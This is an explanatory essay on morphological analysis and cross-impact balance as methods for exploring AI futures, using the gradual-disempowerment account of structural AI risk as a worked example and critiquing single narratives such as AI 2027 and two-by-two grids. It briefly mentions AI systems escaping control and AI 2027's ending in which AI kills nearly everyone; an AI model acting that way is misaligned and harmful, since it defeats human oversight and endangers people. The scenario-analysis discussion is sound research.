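# Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance as ways to generate AI futures

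## Why build futures from combinations of factors instead of a few stories?

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance (CIB) are methods for exploring the future of systems in which many uncertain things change at once. In both, analysts break the future into factors, list a few possible values for each, and consider every way of combining them. In morphological analysis, they then discard the combinations whose parts cannot coexist. In CIB, they also score how strongly each value promotes or hinders the others, and keep the combinations that those influences support. Analysts have applied the methods to rocket engines, energy policy and carbon emissions, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI). Both methods produce a survey of possibilities rather than a forecast. Because people choose the factors and make the judgements, the survey may widen their view or merely organise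 their existing biases.

### Structural AI risk

Structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes economies, politics and culture, without any single accident or misuse. Much of the writing on AI risk instead concerns accidents, such as a system escaping control, and misuse, such as somebody building a weapon with AI's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of structural risk. It starts from the observation that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent.

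Kulveit and colleagues describe one chain of events that runs from work through tax to political influence. If AI systems came to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, firms that kept human staff would lose ground to firms that did not, and money would stop flowing mainly to workers. Governments would then rely on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes from their citizens, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to its population. Nobody has to intend this outcome, and each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

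A measure that repairs the economy can weaken politics. Kulveit and colleagues think that if the state paid everyone an income out of the AI profits, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The damage can also spread from politics back to the economy, since firms with growing wealth can lobby for rules that make them wealthier still. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event.

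People dispute this chain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. If progress stalled halfway, the chain might stop at higher unemployment and a tax base that still consists mostly of human earnings. Exploring the risk therefore requires varying the pace of AI, the tax base and the political response separately, then checking which of their values can occur together. The two usual ways of writing scenarios make that difficult.

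### One detailed story

The best-known recent example of a single narrative is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI automates programming, then AI research, and within about a year outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. A committee must choose whether to race against China or slow down. AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 in the "race" ending, while humans keep control in the "slowdown" ending. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy but called the result one of many possible futures. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo presents the team's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a proposal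 and not a prediction.

Telling a single story has advantages. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a scenario feels more pressing to readers than an abstract argument and gives critics something concrete to disagree with. The team also offered prizes for rival scenarios. But Lifland acknowledged that moving the story's date by a year or two, or doubling its pace, would have required so much rewriting that the team made few such changes. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable. Such an ending may be geopolitically implausible, or it may equally be that a handful of writers couldn't picture a plausible one, and a single storyline offers no way to tell which.

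A subtler problem with following the likeliest path is that the path as a whole can be unlikely. Lifland imagined a 3 per cent chance each month of some very strange event. A writer who picks the likeliest course every month will leave out all such events. Yet over two years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent, so a story without any is more likely to be wrong than right.

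Detail raises the opposite problem, since it makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and because no probability exceeds 1, the pair can never be likelier than either event alone. People's intuitions regularly break this rule, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested it on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion with the suspension. The invasion supplied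 a cause, and the cause made the outcome easier to believe. Since the groups were separate, no individual forecaster contradicted himself. A reader who meets one vivid scenario, and never sees the bare claim beside it, is in the same position.

Long chains make the gap wider. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole has a chance of about 11 per cent, although no single step would strike a reader as far-fetched. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios also favour an outcome reached by a string of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. Structural harm may well belong to that neglected kind. Ten independent routes to it with a 5 per cent chance each would give a 40 per cent chance that at least one comes about, and none of the ten would make a very persuasive story. (The numbers are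 only an illustration, and real routes would hardly be independent.)

None of this refutes *AI 2027*. Whatever happens will include details that looked unlikely beforehand, and Lifland himself gave the particular goals of the story's AI systems maybe a 10 or 20 per cent chance. But one story can draw attention away from others. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argues that popular fiction can anchor audiences to extreme or misleading narratives and keep more nuanced ones from being heard. *AI 2027* has much more research behind it than a film script, but it was also meant for a wide audience, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. It probably has the same effect to some degree.

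### Two axes, four futures

The common alternative is a two-by-two grid. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) instructs its teams to pick two drivers of change and cross them. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) reports that researchers regard this as the standard approach, although practitioners interpret it quite differently. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the textbook procedure, in which a group lists the forces at work, clusters them, and ranks the clusters by impact and by uncertainty. The top two become the axes, each with two extreme but plausible ends, and the four corners become four stories.

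The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses two axes, the advance of AI and the readiness of the workforce. The Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) describes the resulting futures for 2030. In "supercharged progress", AI raises productivity and workers move quickly into new roles, while safety nets and governance lag. The "age of displacement" combines fast AI progress with slow retraining, unemployment and social division. In the "co-pilot economy", AI advances step by step and supports human experts. In "stalled progress", both skills and adoption fall behind.

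Four futures are easy to remember, and they at least stop a planner from preparing for only one. But safety nets lag in "supercharged progress" because the writers added that detail, and none of the four futures combines fast AI, a ready workforce and strong safety nets. The grid treats the state of public institutions as a background detail, although it is one of the main uncertainties for structural risk. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, offers more variety, with five core scenarios and ten endings, but its core scenarios also rest on two variables: how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is.

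In the textbook procedure, a third factor can only replace one of the first two. This happens when one of the four corners looks implausible. The group should then conclude that its two factors are not independent, merge them into one axis and bring in a substitute. The procedure thus treats dependence between factors as a fault to remove, although that dependence is what a study of structural risk needs to examine. Kulveit and colleagues argue, for instance, that people and firms will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over the tasks that use them. If so, the Forum's two axes are linked, because advances in AI erode workforce readiness. All four corners may still be possible, but a grid cannot show the link.

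Roth and colleagues add that the two ends of an axis often don't span the full range of possibilities. They examine a grid on digital transformation whose policy axis runs from laissez-faire to active system-building, which leaves out central planning.

### Descriptors, states and configurations

Morphological analysis and CIB keep the grid's idea of crossing factors and drop its limit of two. A *descriptor* is a factor whose future state is uncertain; some studies call it a parameter, a dimension or a critical uncertainty. A *state*, or condition, is one of its possible values. The table of all descriptors and their states is a *morphological box*. Here is a very small one for the chain from work to political influence:

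| Descriptor | One state | Another state |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of household income | Wages | State payments |
| Main source of tax revenue | People's earnings | AI profits |
| Citizens' political influence | Strong | Weak |

A *configuration* is a choice of one state for every descriptor, before any screening. Work on CIB, including *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), often calls this a scenario. With three descriptors of two states each, the box defines 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. Kulveit and colleagues fear the configuration with state payments, AI profits and weak influence. Supporters of generous redistribution hope for the same configuration but with strong influence. The dispute between them is over whether the configuration with strong influence can last.

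Others among the eight configurations are easier to overlook. In one, people still live on wages and there has been no mass unemployment, but the state draws most of its revenue from AI profits and citizens have lost their influence. A story that began with job losses would never reach this configuration, yet the rentier-state argument applies to it equally, because that argument depends on where the state gets its money. Other configurations look inconsistent. If almost no one earns a wage, for example, taxes on wages can hardly be the main source of revenue. Analysts rule out such incompatible pairs of conditions in a step called cross-consistency assessment.

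There is some evidence that people judge a combination of factors more accurately when they first judge each factor separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65 per cent of respondents gave the combined group the higher figure, which is impossible. When other students also had to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before judging the combination, the error rate was 31 per cent. This supports morphological analysis and CIB only indirectly, because the students were estimating frequencies, which neither method requires.

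A larger box can contain more futures than anyone can read. Ten descriptors with three states each define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations. Analysts need a rule for cutting them down, and even then they usually write up only a few as the *scenario set*, the futures that users finally receive. These write-ups are stories again, and just as persuasive. A configuration of ten states is also a conjunction, so, like a narrative, it cannot be more probable than any one of its parts. Its advantage is that analysts can also examine its neighbours, which differ from it in one or two states.

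### Two lines of descent

The box comes from Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, who used it on jet and rocket propulsion, among other things. He meant it for problems with many dimensions that are hard to measure, where a causal model or simulation would not work well. In the 1970s the American analyst Russell Rhyne applied the idea to whole societies and called it *field anomaly relaxation*. The "field" is the social situation as a whole, and "relaxing" its anomalies means removing combinations that do not fit together. From the 1990s Tom Ritchey, working in Sweden, developed a computer-aided version, which made larger boxes practical because software could apply the analysts' judgements on pairs to every configuration at once.

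CIB grew out of a different question, which was how one event changes the prospects of another. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer first explored this in the 1960s with a card game called *Future*. In 1968, Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis, in which experts record their judgements of such influences in a matrix. The technique became popular but was criticised, partly because its users built elaborate calculations on expert opinion. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) presents CIB as an answer to that complaint. Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. Experts typically score each influence with a whole number from −3 to +3, and simple addition shows which configurations sustain themselves. In his teaching example, on the opinions of five people who influence one another, 2 of the 243 configurations sustain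 themselves.

It would be a mistake to treat those two as forecasts or to give each an even chance, because the count depends on which descriptors and states the analysts chose, and neither method assigns probabilities to futures. The lack of probabilities suits AI. Avin holds that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that several can widen the range of futures people consider and so reduce surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, similarly advises policymakers to prepare for a range of AI futures and not optimise around a single estimate. Planners who follow this advice still need to know which futures belong in the range, and a morphological box can only contain the ones that its makers' descriptors and states allow.

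## How does a morphological box turn factors into futures?

*Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) quotes Zwicky's five-step summary of his procedure from a 1966 book. The analyst states the problem concisely, finds every factor that might matter to its solution, builds the box, examines every configuration in it, and puts the most suitable ones into practice. Zwicky (1948) argued in the Halley lecture at Oxford that people who first survey all the possible solutions will choose more rationally than people who start haphazardly on one.

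Zwicky tried this on energy, crossing a list of its forms with itself to find every possible conversion. Ritchey's version has three descriptors: the form of the energy at the start, in transmission and in storage. Each has the same five states (kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal and nuclear), which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 configurations. One of these, kinetic to electrical to chemical, describes a hydroelectric plant that charges a battery. Another, chemical to thermal to kinetic, describes a combustion engine that spins a flywheel.

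Zwicky's fourth step requires looking through all the configurations, which one person could do in an afternoon if there were 125. But when Swedish defence researchers studied the future of their country's bomb shelters, their box had ten descriptors and more than 100,000 configurations. Russell Rhyne and, independently, Ute von Reibnitz of the Battelle institute in Switzerland had already found a way to handle boxes of that size. They judged states two at a time and threw out every configuration that contained an impossible pair. Ritchey calls this step cross-consistency assessment.

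Futures work also changes Zwicky's last step. An analyst of AI futures chooses which few to write up, and cannot pick the best one the way an engineer can pick the best engine and build it.

### Choosing descriptors and states

The invented box below follows the chain from work to political influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and adds competition and culture. It is deliberately crude to keep the arithmetic short.

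| Descriptor | One state | Another state |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between firms and countries | Restrained | Intense |
| Human work | Needed | Mostly replaceable |
| State revenue | Mainly wage taxes | Mainly AI capital |
| Political responsiveness | High | Low |
| Culture | Made mostly by people | Made mostly by AI |

"AI capital" means AI systems and the firms that run them, which a government can tax or own.

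The states of a descriptor should exclude one another, because a configuration takes only one state from each descriptor. The revenue states include the word "mainly" because most governments tax both wages and capital, but only one can be the main source. In *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) also allows descriptors whose states can hold at the same time, if the analysts define them that way and handle their logic accordingly.

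The states should also cover every case, but the invented box omits governments funded mainly by oil or land taxes. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a partial safeguard. If a group finds that a state is incompatible with every state of another descriptor, the software requires the group to add a state such as "none of the above". Adding "mainly other sources" to the revenue row would increase the number of combinations in the invented box by half.

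People often disagree about how finely to divide a descriptor. Ritchey advises accepting the longer list of states for the time being. The group can later merge two neighbouring states if they receive identical judgements throughout, or split a state that proves too broad to judge. "Intense" competition might well need splitting, because a price war between companies and an arms race between countries could affect politics quite differently.

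Ritchey calls the pair judgements a "garbage detector" because they expose vague ideas: nobody can decide whether two vague ideas are compatible. The judgements are much less useful for finding missing descriptors. The invented box has no row for military force, so its futures don't distinguish army rule from civilian rule. A group could judge every pair in the box without noticing this omission.

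Zwicky himself made an omission of this kind. In *The Power of Morphological Thinking*, Dyson (2020) recounts that in 1940 Zwicky urged British scientists to hang explosives from long wires in the path of German bombers. The physicist Patrick Blackett rejected the idea as impractical. Dyson adds that Zwicky never imagined microwave radar or computer-aided codebreaking, the two inventions that gave Britain and later the United States an advantage. Dyson also repeats an old joke that the method works only for Zwicky.

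### Counting configurations and pairs

Suppose a box has N descriptors, with v₁, v₂, … and v_N states. Then

configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

pairs = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two different descriptors i and j.

If every descriptor has the same number of states v, these become

configurations = v^N

pairs = ½N(N − 1) × v².

The term ½N(N − 1) is the number of ways to choose two descriptors, and v² is the number of ways to take one state from each. The invented box has 2⁵ = 32 configurations and 10 × 4 = 40 pairs of states. The general formula applies when descriptors have different numbers of states. Ritchey's model of how prepared Swedish rescue services were for hazardous-materials accidents had five descriptors with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 states, which gives 768 configurations and 144 pairs.

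In a box as small as the invented one, judging pairs saves no work, because there are more pairs than configurations. The saving comes with size, as these figures for descriptors with three states each illustrate:

| Descriptors | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 90 | 243 |
| 10 | 405 | 59,049 |
| 15 | 945 | 14,348,907 |

Each new descriptor triples the number of configurations, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of descriptors. At a minute each, a group could judge the 405 pairs in a box with ten descriptors in under seven hours, but reading its 59,049 configurations would take about 25 working weeks of 40 hours. Ruling out one pair of states removes every configuration that contains it, which in this box is 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations, or one ninth of the total.

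### Judging the pairs

For each pair of states, the group asks whether both can exist in the same future. Zwicky and Rhyne worked by hand and answered only yes or no. Ritchey's groups use three marks: a hyphen for a good fit, a K for something possible but unlikely or problematic, and an X for something impossible. They should write down the reason for any judgement that is not obvious, because clients will ask why a pair is impossible and may also ask for an example of a pair the group has left open.

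In the invented box, the obvious pair to mark with an X is "mostly replaceable" work and "mainly wage taxes", because wage taxes can't be the main source of revenue when hardly anyone earns a wage. The other three descriptors can each take either state, so the X removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 configurations and leaves 24.

Even this judgement assumes that firms shed workers they do not need. "Replaceable" workers are not necessarily replaced, since a government could require firms to keep paying them. A group that took this possibility seriously would either leave the pair open or rename the state "mostly replaced". The rest of the example keeps the assumption and the X.

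Before judging the individual pairs, a group should ask whether the two descriptors constrain each other directly. Ritchey warns that beginners tend to find incompatibilities everywhere because they reason through indirect links. For example, someone might reason that intense competition drives firms to replace workers, which removes wages, so "intense" competition is incompatible with "mainly wage taxes". Adding a second X, for this pair, would remove four more configurations, all with intense competition, firms that still need human work, and a state funded mainly by wage taxes. Many rich countries look roughly like this now. The link between work and revenue already accounts for the loss of wage taxes, so the second X would only remove cases in which competition has not replaced the workers.

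Ritchey reports that the assessment usually leaves between 1 and 10 per cent of the configurations. In the invented box, 75 per cent remain. Ritchey observes that a large share often remains in boxes about the long-term future, because people can rarely rule out distant developments with confidence. A carefully assessed box about AI is therefore likely to leave more futures than its users want, and they will be tempted to strike out pairs for weaker reasons.

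### Logical, empirical and normative exclusions

Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for an X. One is logical contradiction, which follows from what the words mean, so no evidence could resolve it. In the shelter study, the descriptor for where to build had the state "only largest cities", while the descriptor for policy had a state in which everyone in Sweden got shelter of the same quality. Ritchey still considers such contradictions worth keeping in a box. In this case, one descriptor came from a technical and economic study and the other from a government programme, so the contradiction exposed a conflict between positions that people held.

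Empirical incompatibility rests on knowledge of how the world works. A box on disaster planning in Japan combined types of hazard with ways to reduce risk, and the analysts struck out the pairing of earthquakes with prevention because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. An empirical X depends on current knowledge and technology, so in a box about AI it may go out of date within months. The X for replaceable work and wage taxes is empirical, since it depends on how firms behave.

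Normative exclusions remove what people consider bad. Ritchey divides these into practical and ethical judgements. The fire chiefs working on the hazardous-materials model made a practical judgement when they ruled out specialised equipment for crews with too little training. A rescue service could buy the equipment, but the chiefs thought that would be a waste. An education ministry in Asia faced an ethical question when its box on student assessment included moral values among the things schools might assess. The group had to ask, for each purpose of assessment, whether judging pupils' morals was acceptable.

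Such exclusions make sense when the participants will decide the outcome. A rescue service chooses its own equipment and training, so it can drop a wasteful combination. In foresight, the participants mostly do not control the outcome, and an unacceptable future can still happen. Suppose a group excludes the pairing of "mostly replaceable" work with "low" political responsiveness because no decent society would allow it. This removes four of the 24 configurations. All four combine replaceable work, revenue from AI capital and an unresponsive government, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues warn about, so a box meant to explore structural risk would contain no example of it.

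Ritchey (2022) accepts normative exclusions only if analysts use them with care and label them clearly. Unlabelled exclusions are probably the greater danger, since most people who wanted to strike out a future because they disliked it would call it unrealistic instead of admitting their reason. Ritchey warns against ideological arguments presented as evidence, and Zwicky conceded in the Halley lecture that the method is harder to apply in sociology and statecraft, where "prejudices, conventions and narrow ideologies interfere".

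Pessimists can make a similar mistake. Someone who finds the comparison with oil states convincing may mark "mainly AI capital" and "high" responsiveness as incompatible. That X cuts the 24 configurations to 16, and in every remaining future with replaceable work, the government is unresponsive. This would look like a finding about AI and democracy, but it would come from the group's single mark. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that a state with such revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens, which makes high responsiveness less likely but not impossible.

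A K would reflect the doubt about that pair more accurately. According to Kempf's *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (2015), Ritchey's software lets users switch configurations with a K on and off. A group can therefore report 24 futures with the doubtful pair and 16 without it, so readers can see how much the count depends on that judgement.

### From surviving configurations to a scenario set

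Once the group has judged the pairs, it can use the box to answer "what if" questions by fixing one or more states and seeing which others remain possible. If work is mostly replaceable, for example, revenue must come mainly from AI capital, while competition, responsiveness and culture stay open. If revenue comes mainly from wage taxes, firms must still need human work. The group can start from any descriptor, so a finance ministry could begin with revenue and a trade union with work.

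Twenty-four futures are still too many to write up, so the analysts group them. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes this step with an example from Norwegian defence planning. The box covers external threats to Norway and has four descriptors: the actor, its goal, its method and its means. After excluding the impossible combinations, the analysts sort the rest into non-overlapping classes that together cover every case. A planner who prepares for one scenario from each class has considered every type of threat the box allows.

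The invented box divides neatly by work and revenue:

- firms need human work and the state lives on wage taxes (8 configurations);
- firms need human work but the state lives on AI capital (8);
- most work is replaceable and the state lives on AI capital (8).

If the analysts write one story for each class, readers won't see 21 of the 24 futures. Half the configurations in the last class have a responsive government, but readers will probably take whichever kind of government the analysts choose as the natural result of automation. Grouping by responsiveness would avoid this, but it would give two classes of 12 that hide the differences between economies. The pair judgements don't show which grouping is better.

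Kempf's thesis proposes a more visual approach, in which a program places the surviving configurations on a flat map. Those that share many states appear close together, so analysts can see clusters. In the invented box, the simplest measure of distance is the number of descriptors on which two configurations differ, from 1 to 5. Analysts could then choose configurations that lie far apart. The map still depends on the choice of descriptors. If four were about the economy and one about politics, the map would make political differences look small.

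### When every pair is possible but the whole is not

Judging states in pairs misses conflicts that arise only among three or more. Kempf illustrates this with a box for planning a holiday. A ten-day holiday can cost less than 500 euros, a weekend at an all-inclusive hotel can also cost less than 500 euros, and a stay at such a hotel can last ten days. But ten days at an all-inclusive hotel for less than 500 euros is unrealistic. Removing impossible pairs cut the box from 16,200 configurations to 4,641, and 18 of those still contained this combination.

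A similar conflict can occur in public finance among three states from a different box: a generous government income for everyone, little tax on AI firms, and wages that are a small part of national income. Suppose national income is 100, divided between wages and the profits of AI firms, and the generous income costs 40.

- Generous income and little tax on AI firms are compatible. If wages are 80, a 50 per cent tax on them raises the 40.
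- Generous income and small wages are compatible. If wages are 20 and AI profits 80, a 50 per cent tax on the profits raises the 40.
- Little tax on AI firms and small wages are compatible, as long as the state pays people little.

Now put the three together. With wages at 20 and a 5 per cent tax on AI profits, the state collects 4 from the firms. Even if it confiscated every wage, it would have only 24. None of the three pairs deserves an X, so the configuration survives the assessment, although no government could pay for it. (The sums leave out state ownership of AI firms, large sales of natural resources and heavy borrowing. A group that thought any of these likely would have to include it in the box.)

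Conflicts of this sort could be common in structural risk. Kempf notes that if the descriptors were fully independent, there would be no impossible triples. Wages, taxes and public spending are not independent, and neither are most of the factors that Kulveit and colleagues discuss.

Checking every triple of states is usually too much work. Ten descriptors with three states each contain 3,240 triples, eight times the number of pairs. Rhyne instead read through each surviving configuration as a whole, which was practical in one study because the pair judgements had cut 189,000 configurations to fewer than 100. For larger boxes, Kempf suggests looking first at trios of descriptors (a box with six descriptors has only 20) and judging the individual states only in trios where a conflict seems likely.

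Adding a well-chosen descriptor can also replace the impossible triple with impossible pairs. Suppose the group adds "who pays for the state", with the states "wage earners", "AI firms" and "nobody pays much". Wage earners can't pay if wages are small, AI firms can't pay if they face little tax, and there can be no generous income if nobody pays much. Once the group strikes out these three pairs, the triple disappears because no payer is compatible with it. The other seven combinations of the original three descriptors survive. However, somebody has to notice the problem with the triple before the group can add a descriptor to fix it.

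### Coexistence without causes

The assessment is symmetric. If replaceable work is compatible with revenue from AI capital, the reverse is also true, so one mark covers both. Ritchey therefore needs only half a matrix, with 40 entries for the invented box. Participants may use causal arguments when discussing a pair, but the mark records only whether the two states can coexist.

The record therefore leaves out much of the dispute about structural risk. Revenue from AI capital might make a government less responsive, as in a rentier state, or a responsive government might tax AI capital because voters demand it. These two influences run in opposite causal directions and have opposing effects, yet both are consistent with the same judgement, that revenue from AI capital can occur with either kind of government.

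The assessment also cannot distinguish a lasting arrangement from a brief one. Four of the 24 surviving configurations have intense competition, replaceable work and revenue from AI capital. In one of them, the government is responsive and people make most of the culture, while in another the government is unresponsive and AI makes most of it. If competition and the new source of revenue steadily wore down responsiveness, the first might turn into the second within a few years, and the 40 judgements would not reveal this.

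Zwicky considered it a strength that morphological analysis ignores causes. In his Halley lecture, he praised Michael Faraday for looking for connections among all the phenomena of physics at once, while others followed chains of cause and effect. Ignoring causes matters little for jet engines, because the engineer builds the chosen configuration and its parts stay as they are. Nobody holds a society in place that way, so whether a combination lasts depends on how its parts affect one another. Recording those influences takes a separate entry for each direction, which raises the number of entries for the same box from 40 to 80. Cross-impact balance uses such entries to look for combinations that sustain themselves.

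## How does cross-impact balance find combinations that sustain themselves?

Early cross-impact methods recorded the influences between future events as probabilities. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes an example, the card game *Future*, in which each card named an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely. The program that Gordon and Hayward wrote in 1968 repeated much the same process many times and counted how often each event occurred.

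Experts had trouble with the probabilities, so CIB replaces them with simple scores but keeps the table of influences.

### Influences as probabilities

In later versions of the method, experts estimated how likely each event was and then, for every pair, how likely one event would become if the other occurred. The program turned these estimates into odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. In one of Gordon's examples, an event's probability rises from 25 to 60 per cent if a second event occurs. Its odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 in every run where the second event happens.

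The answers constrain one another. Suppose event A has a 50 per cent chance and event B a 60 per cent chance. Out of 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so both must happen in at least 10. An expert who then says that B makes A impossible has contradicted the earlier estimates. In general,

[P(A) + P(B) − 1] / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B),

which in this case allows only answers between 0.17 and 0.83. Gordon thought such contradictions could be useful, because experts learned something when they had to decide which estimate to change.

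But answers can pass this test and still conflict. In Gordon's example from the chemical industry, the use of plastics has a 15 per cent chance of growing sixfold, and government intervention in innovation has a 20 per cent chance of increasing. If plastics grow, the chance of more intervention rises to 30 per cent, since people will want protection from pollution. If intervention increases, the chance of the plastics boom falls to 10 per cent. Both answers lie within the limits, but the first implies that both events happen together with a probability of 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, and the second implies 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020. To agree with the first answer, the second would have to be 22.5 per cent, which is above the original 15 per cent, so intervention would make the plastics boom *more* likely.

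Both answers are reasonable, since a plastics boom probably would lead to calls for regulation, and regulation could well slow the boom. But the answers describe causes, while a conditional probability only describes how often two things occur together. If A makes B more likely in that sense, B must also make A more likely. The same problem would arise with the two opposing influences between revenue from AI capital and political responsiveness. An expert who believes in both influences cannot express them as a pair of conditional probabilities.

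There were also practical problems. Experts could disagree about whether the first estimate for an event should already allow for the influence of the others. Ten events required 90 conditional estimates and 40 required 1,560, and Gordon remarked that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, concluded that these problems ruled out the technique as a quantitative method in its existing form, but still recommended it for starting discussions and as a rough guide.

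Probabilistic cross-impact analysis has since improved. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, accept that experts find it hard to give estimates that fully obey probability theory. They ask experts how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs, and a program searches for the scenario probabilities that best fit the answers, even if some answers conflict. The ratio, P(A given B) / P(A), is the same in both directions, so one number covers each pair of outcomes. This prevents contradictions like the one in Gordon's example, but the ratio doesn't show which outcome influences the other. Roponen and Salo used the method to study what 3D printing could mean for the Finnish Defence Forces.

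### Scores in place of probabilities

CIB still records the direction of each influence but doesn't use probabilities. For each ordered pair of descriptors, experts judge how strongly every state of one promotes or hinders every state of the other. They usually answer with a whole number from −3 to +3, where 0 means no direct influence. The two opposing influences between revenue and politics would get separate scores with different signs.

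Experts score only direct influences, and the calculation works out the indirect ones. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) argues that people cannot reliably work out indirect influences in their heads. He cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 conclusion that people can handle about seven interacting items at once. Ten descriptors have 90 possible influences between them, and about half of these matter in a typical study, so anyone writing a scenario by intuition would have to weigh about 45 influences together.

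The invented box of competition, work, revenue, politics and culture is small enough to calculate by hand. Assume six influences. Each one adds its weight to the matching state of the other descriptor (first state to first, second to second) and subtracts the same weight from the other state:

- competition influences work with a weight of 2;
- politics influences work with a weight of 1;
- work influences revenue with a weight of 3;
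- work influences culture with a weight of 1;
- revenue influences politics with a weight of 2;
- culture influences politics with a weight of 1.

Nothing in the box influences competition. These weights are purely illustrative. They follow the chain from work to political influence, but no expert supplied them. Written out in full, they give this cross-impact matrix, in which blank cells are zeros:

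| | Work: needed | Work: replaceable | Revenue: wage taxes | Revenue: AI capital | Politics: high | Politics: low | Culture: people | Culture: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: restrained | +2 | −2 | | | | | | |
| Competition: intense | −2 | +2 | | | | | | |
| Work: needed | | | +3 | −3 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Work: replaceable | | | −3 | +3 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Revenue: wage taxes | | | | | +2 | −2 | | |
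| Revenue: AI capital | | | | | −2 | +2 | | |
| Politics: high | +1 | −1 | | | | | | |
| Politics: low | −1 | +1 | | | | | | |
| Culture: people | | | | | +1 | −1 | | |
| Culture: AI | | | | | −1 | +1 | | |

To test a configuration, the analyst picks out the five rows for its states and adds up each column. The total for a state is its *impact score*. In symbols,

θ_jl = Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l).

Here z_i is the state of descriptor i in the configuration, and C_ij(z_i, l) is the score for that state's influence on state l of descriptor j. The sum runs over all descriptors i, so θ_jl is the total support for state l of descriptor j.

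### The rule for a consistent scenario

A configuration is a consistent scenario if every chosen state scores at least as high as its rivals:

θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_jl for every descriptor j and every state l.

Take the configuration with intense competition and everything else in its first state. Competition is fierce, but firms still need workers, the state lives on wage taxes, the government is responsive and people make most of the culture. The sums are:

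| Descriptor | Chosen state | Its score | Rival's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Intense | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Needed | −2 + 1 = −1 | +2 − 1 = +1 | −2 |
| Revenue | Wage taxes | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Politics | High | +2 + 1 = +3 | −2 − 1 = −3 | 6 |
| Culture | People | +1 | −1 | 2 |

The *consistency margin* of a descriptor is the score of its chosen state minus the highest score among its other states. Work has a negative margin because the responsive government supports human work with a weight of only 1, against 2 for competition. A single negative margin makes the whole configuration inconsistent.

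We can find the consistent scenarios without checking all 32 configurations. If competition is restrained, "needed" work receives +2, and politics can lower that score by at most 1, so firms need workers whatever the government is like. Needed work favours wage taxes and human culture, which both favour high responsiveness. The only consistent scenario with restrained competition therefore has every descriptor in its first state. By the same reasoning, the only one with intense competition has every descriptor in its second state. CIB thus keeps two of the 32 configurations, whereas cross-consistency assessment kept 24.

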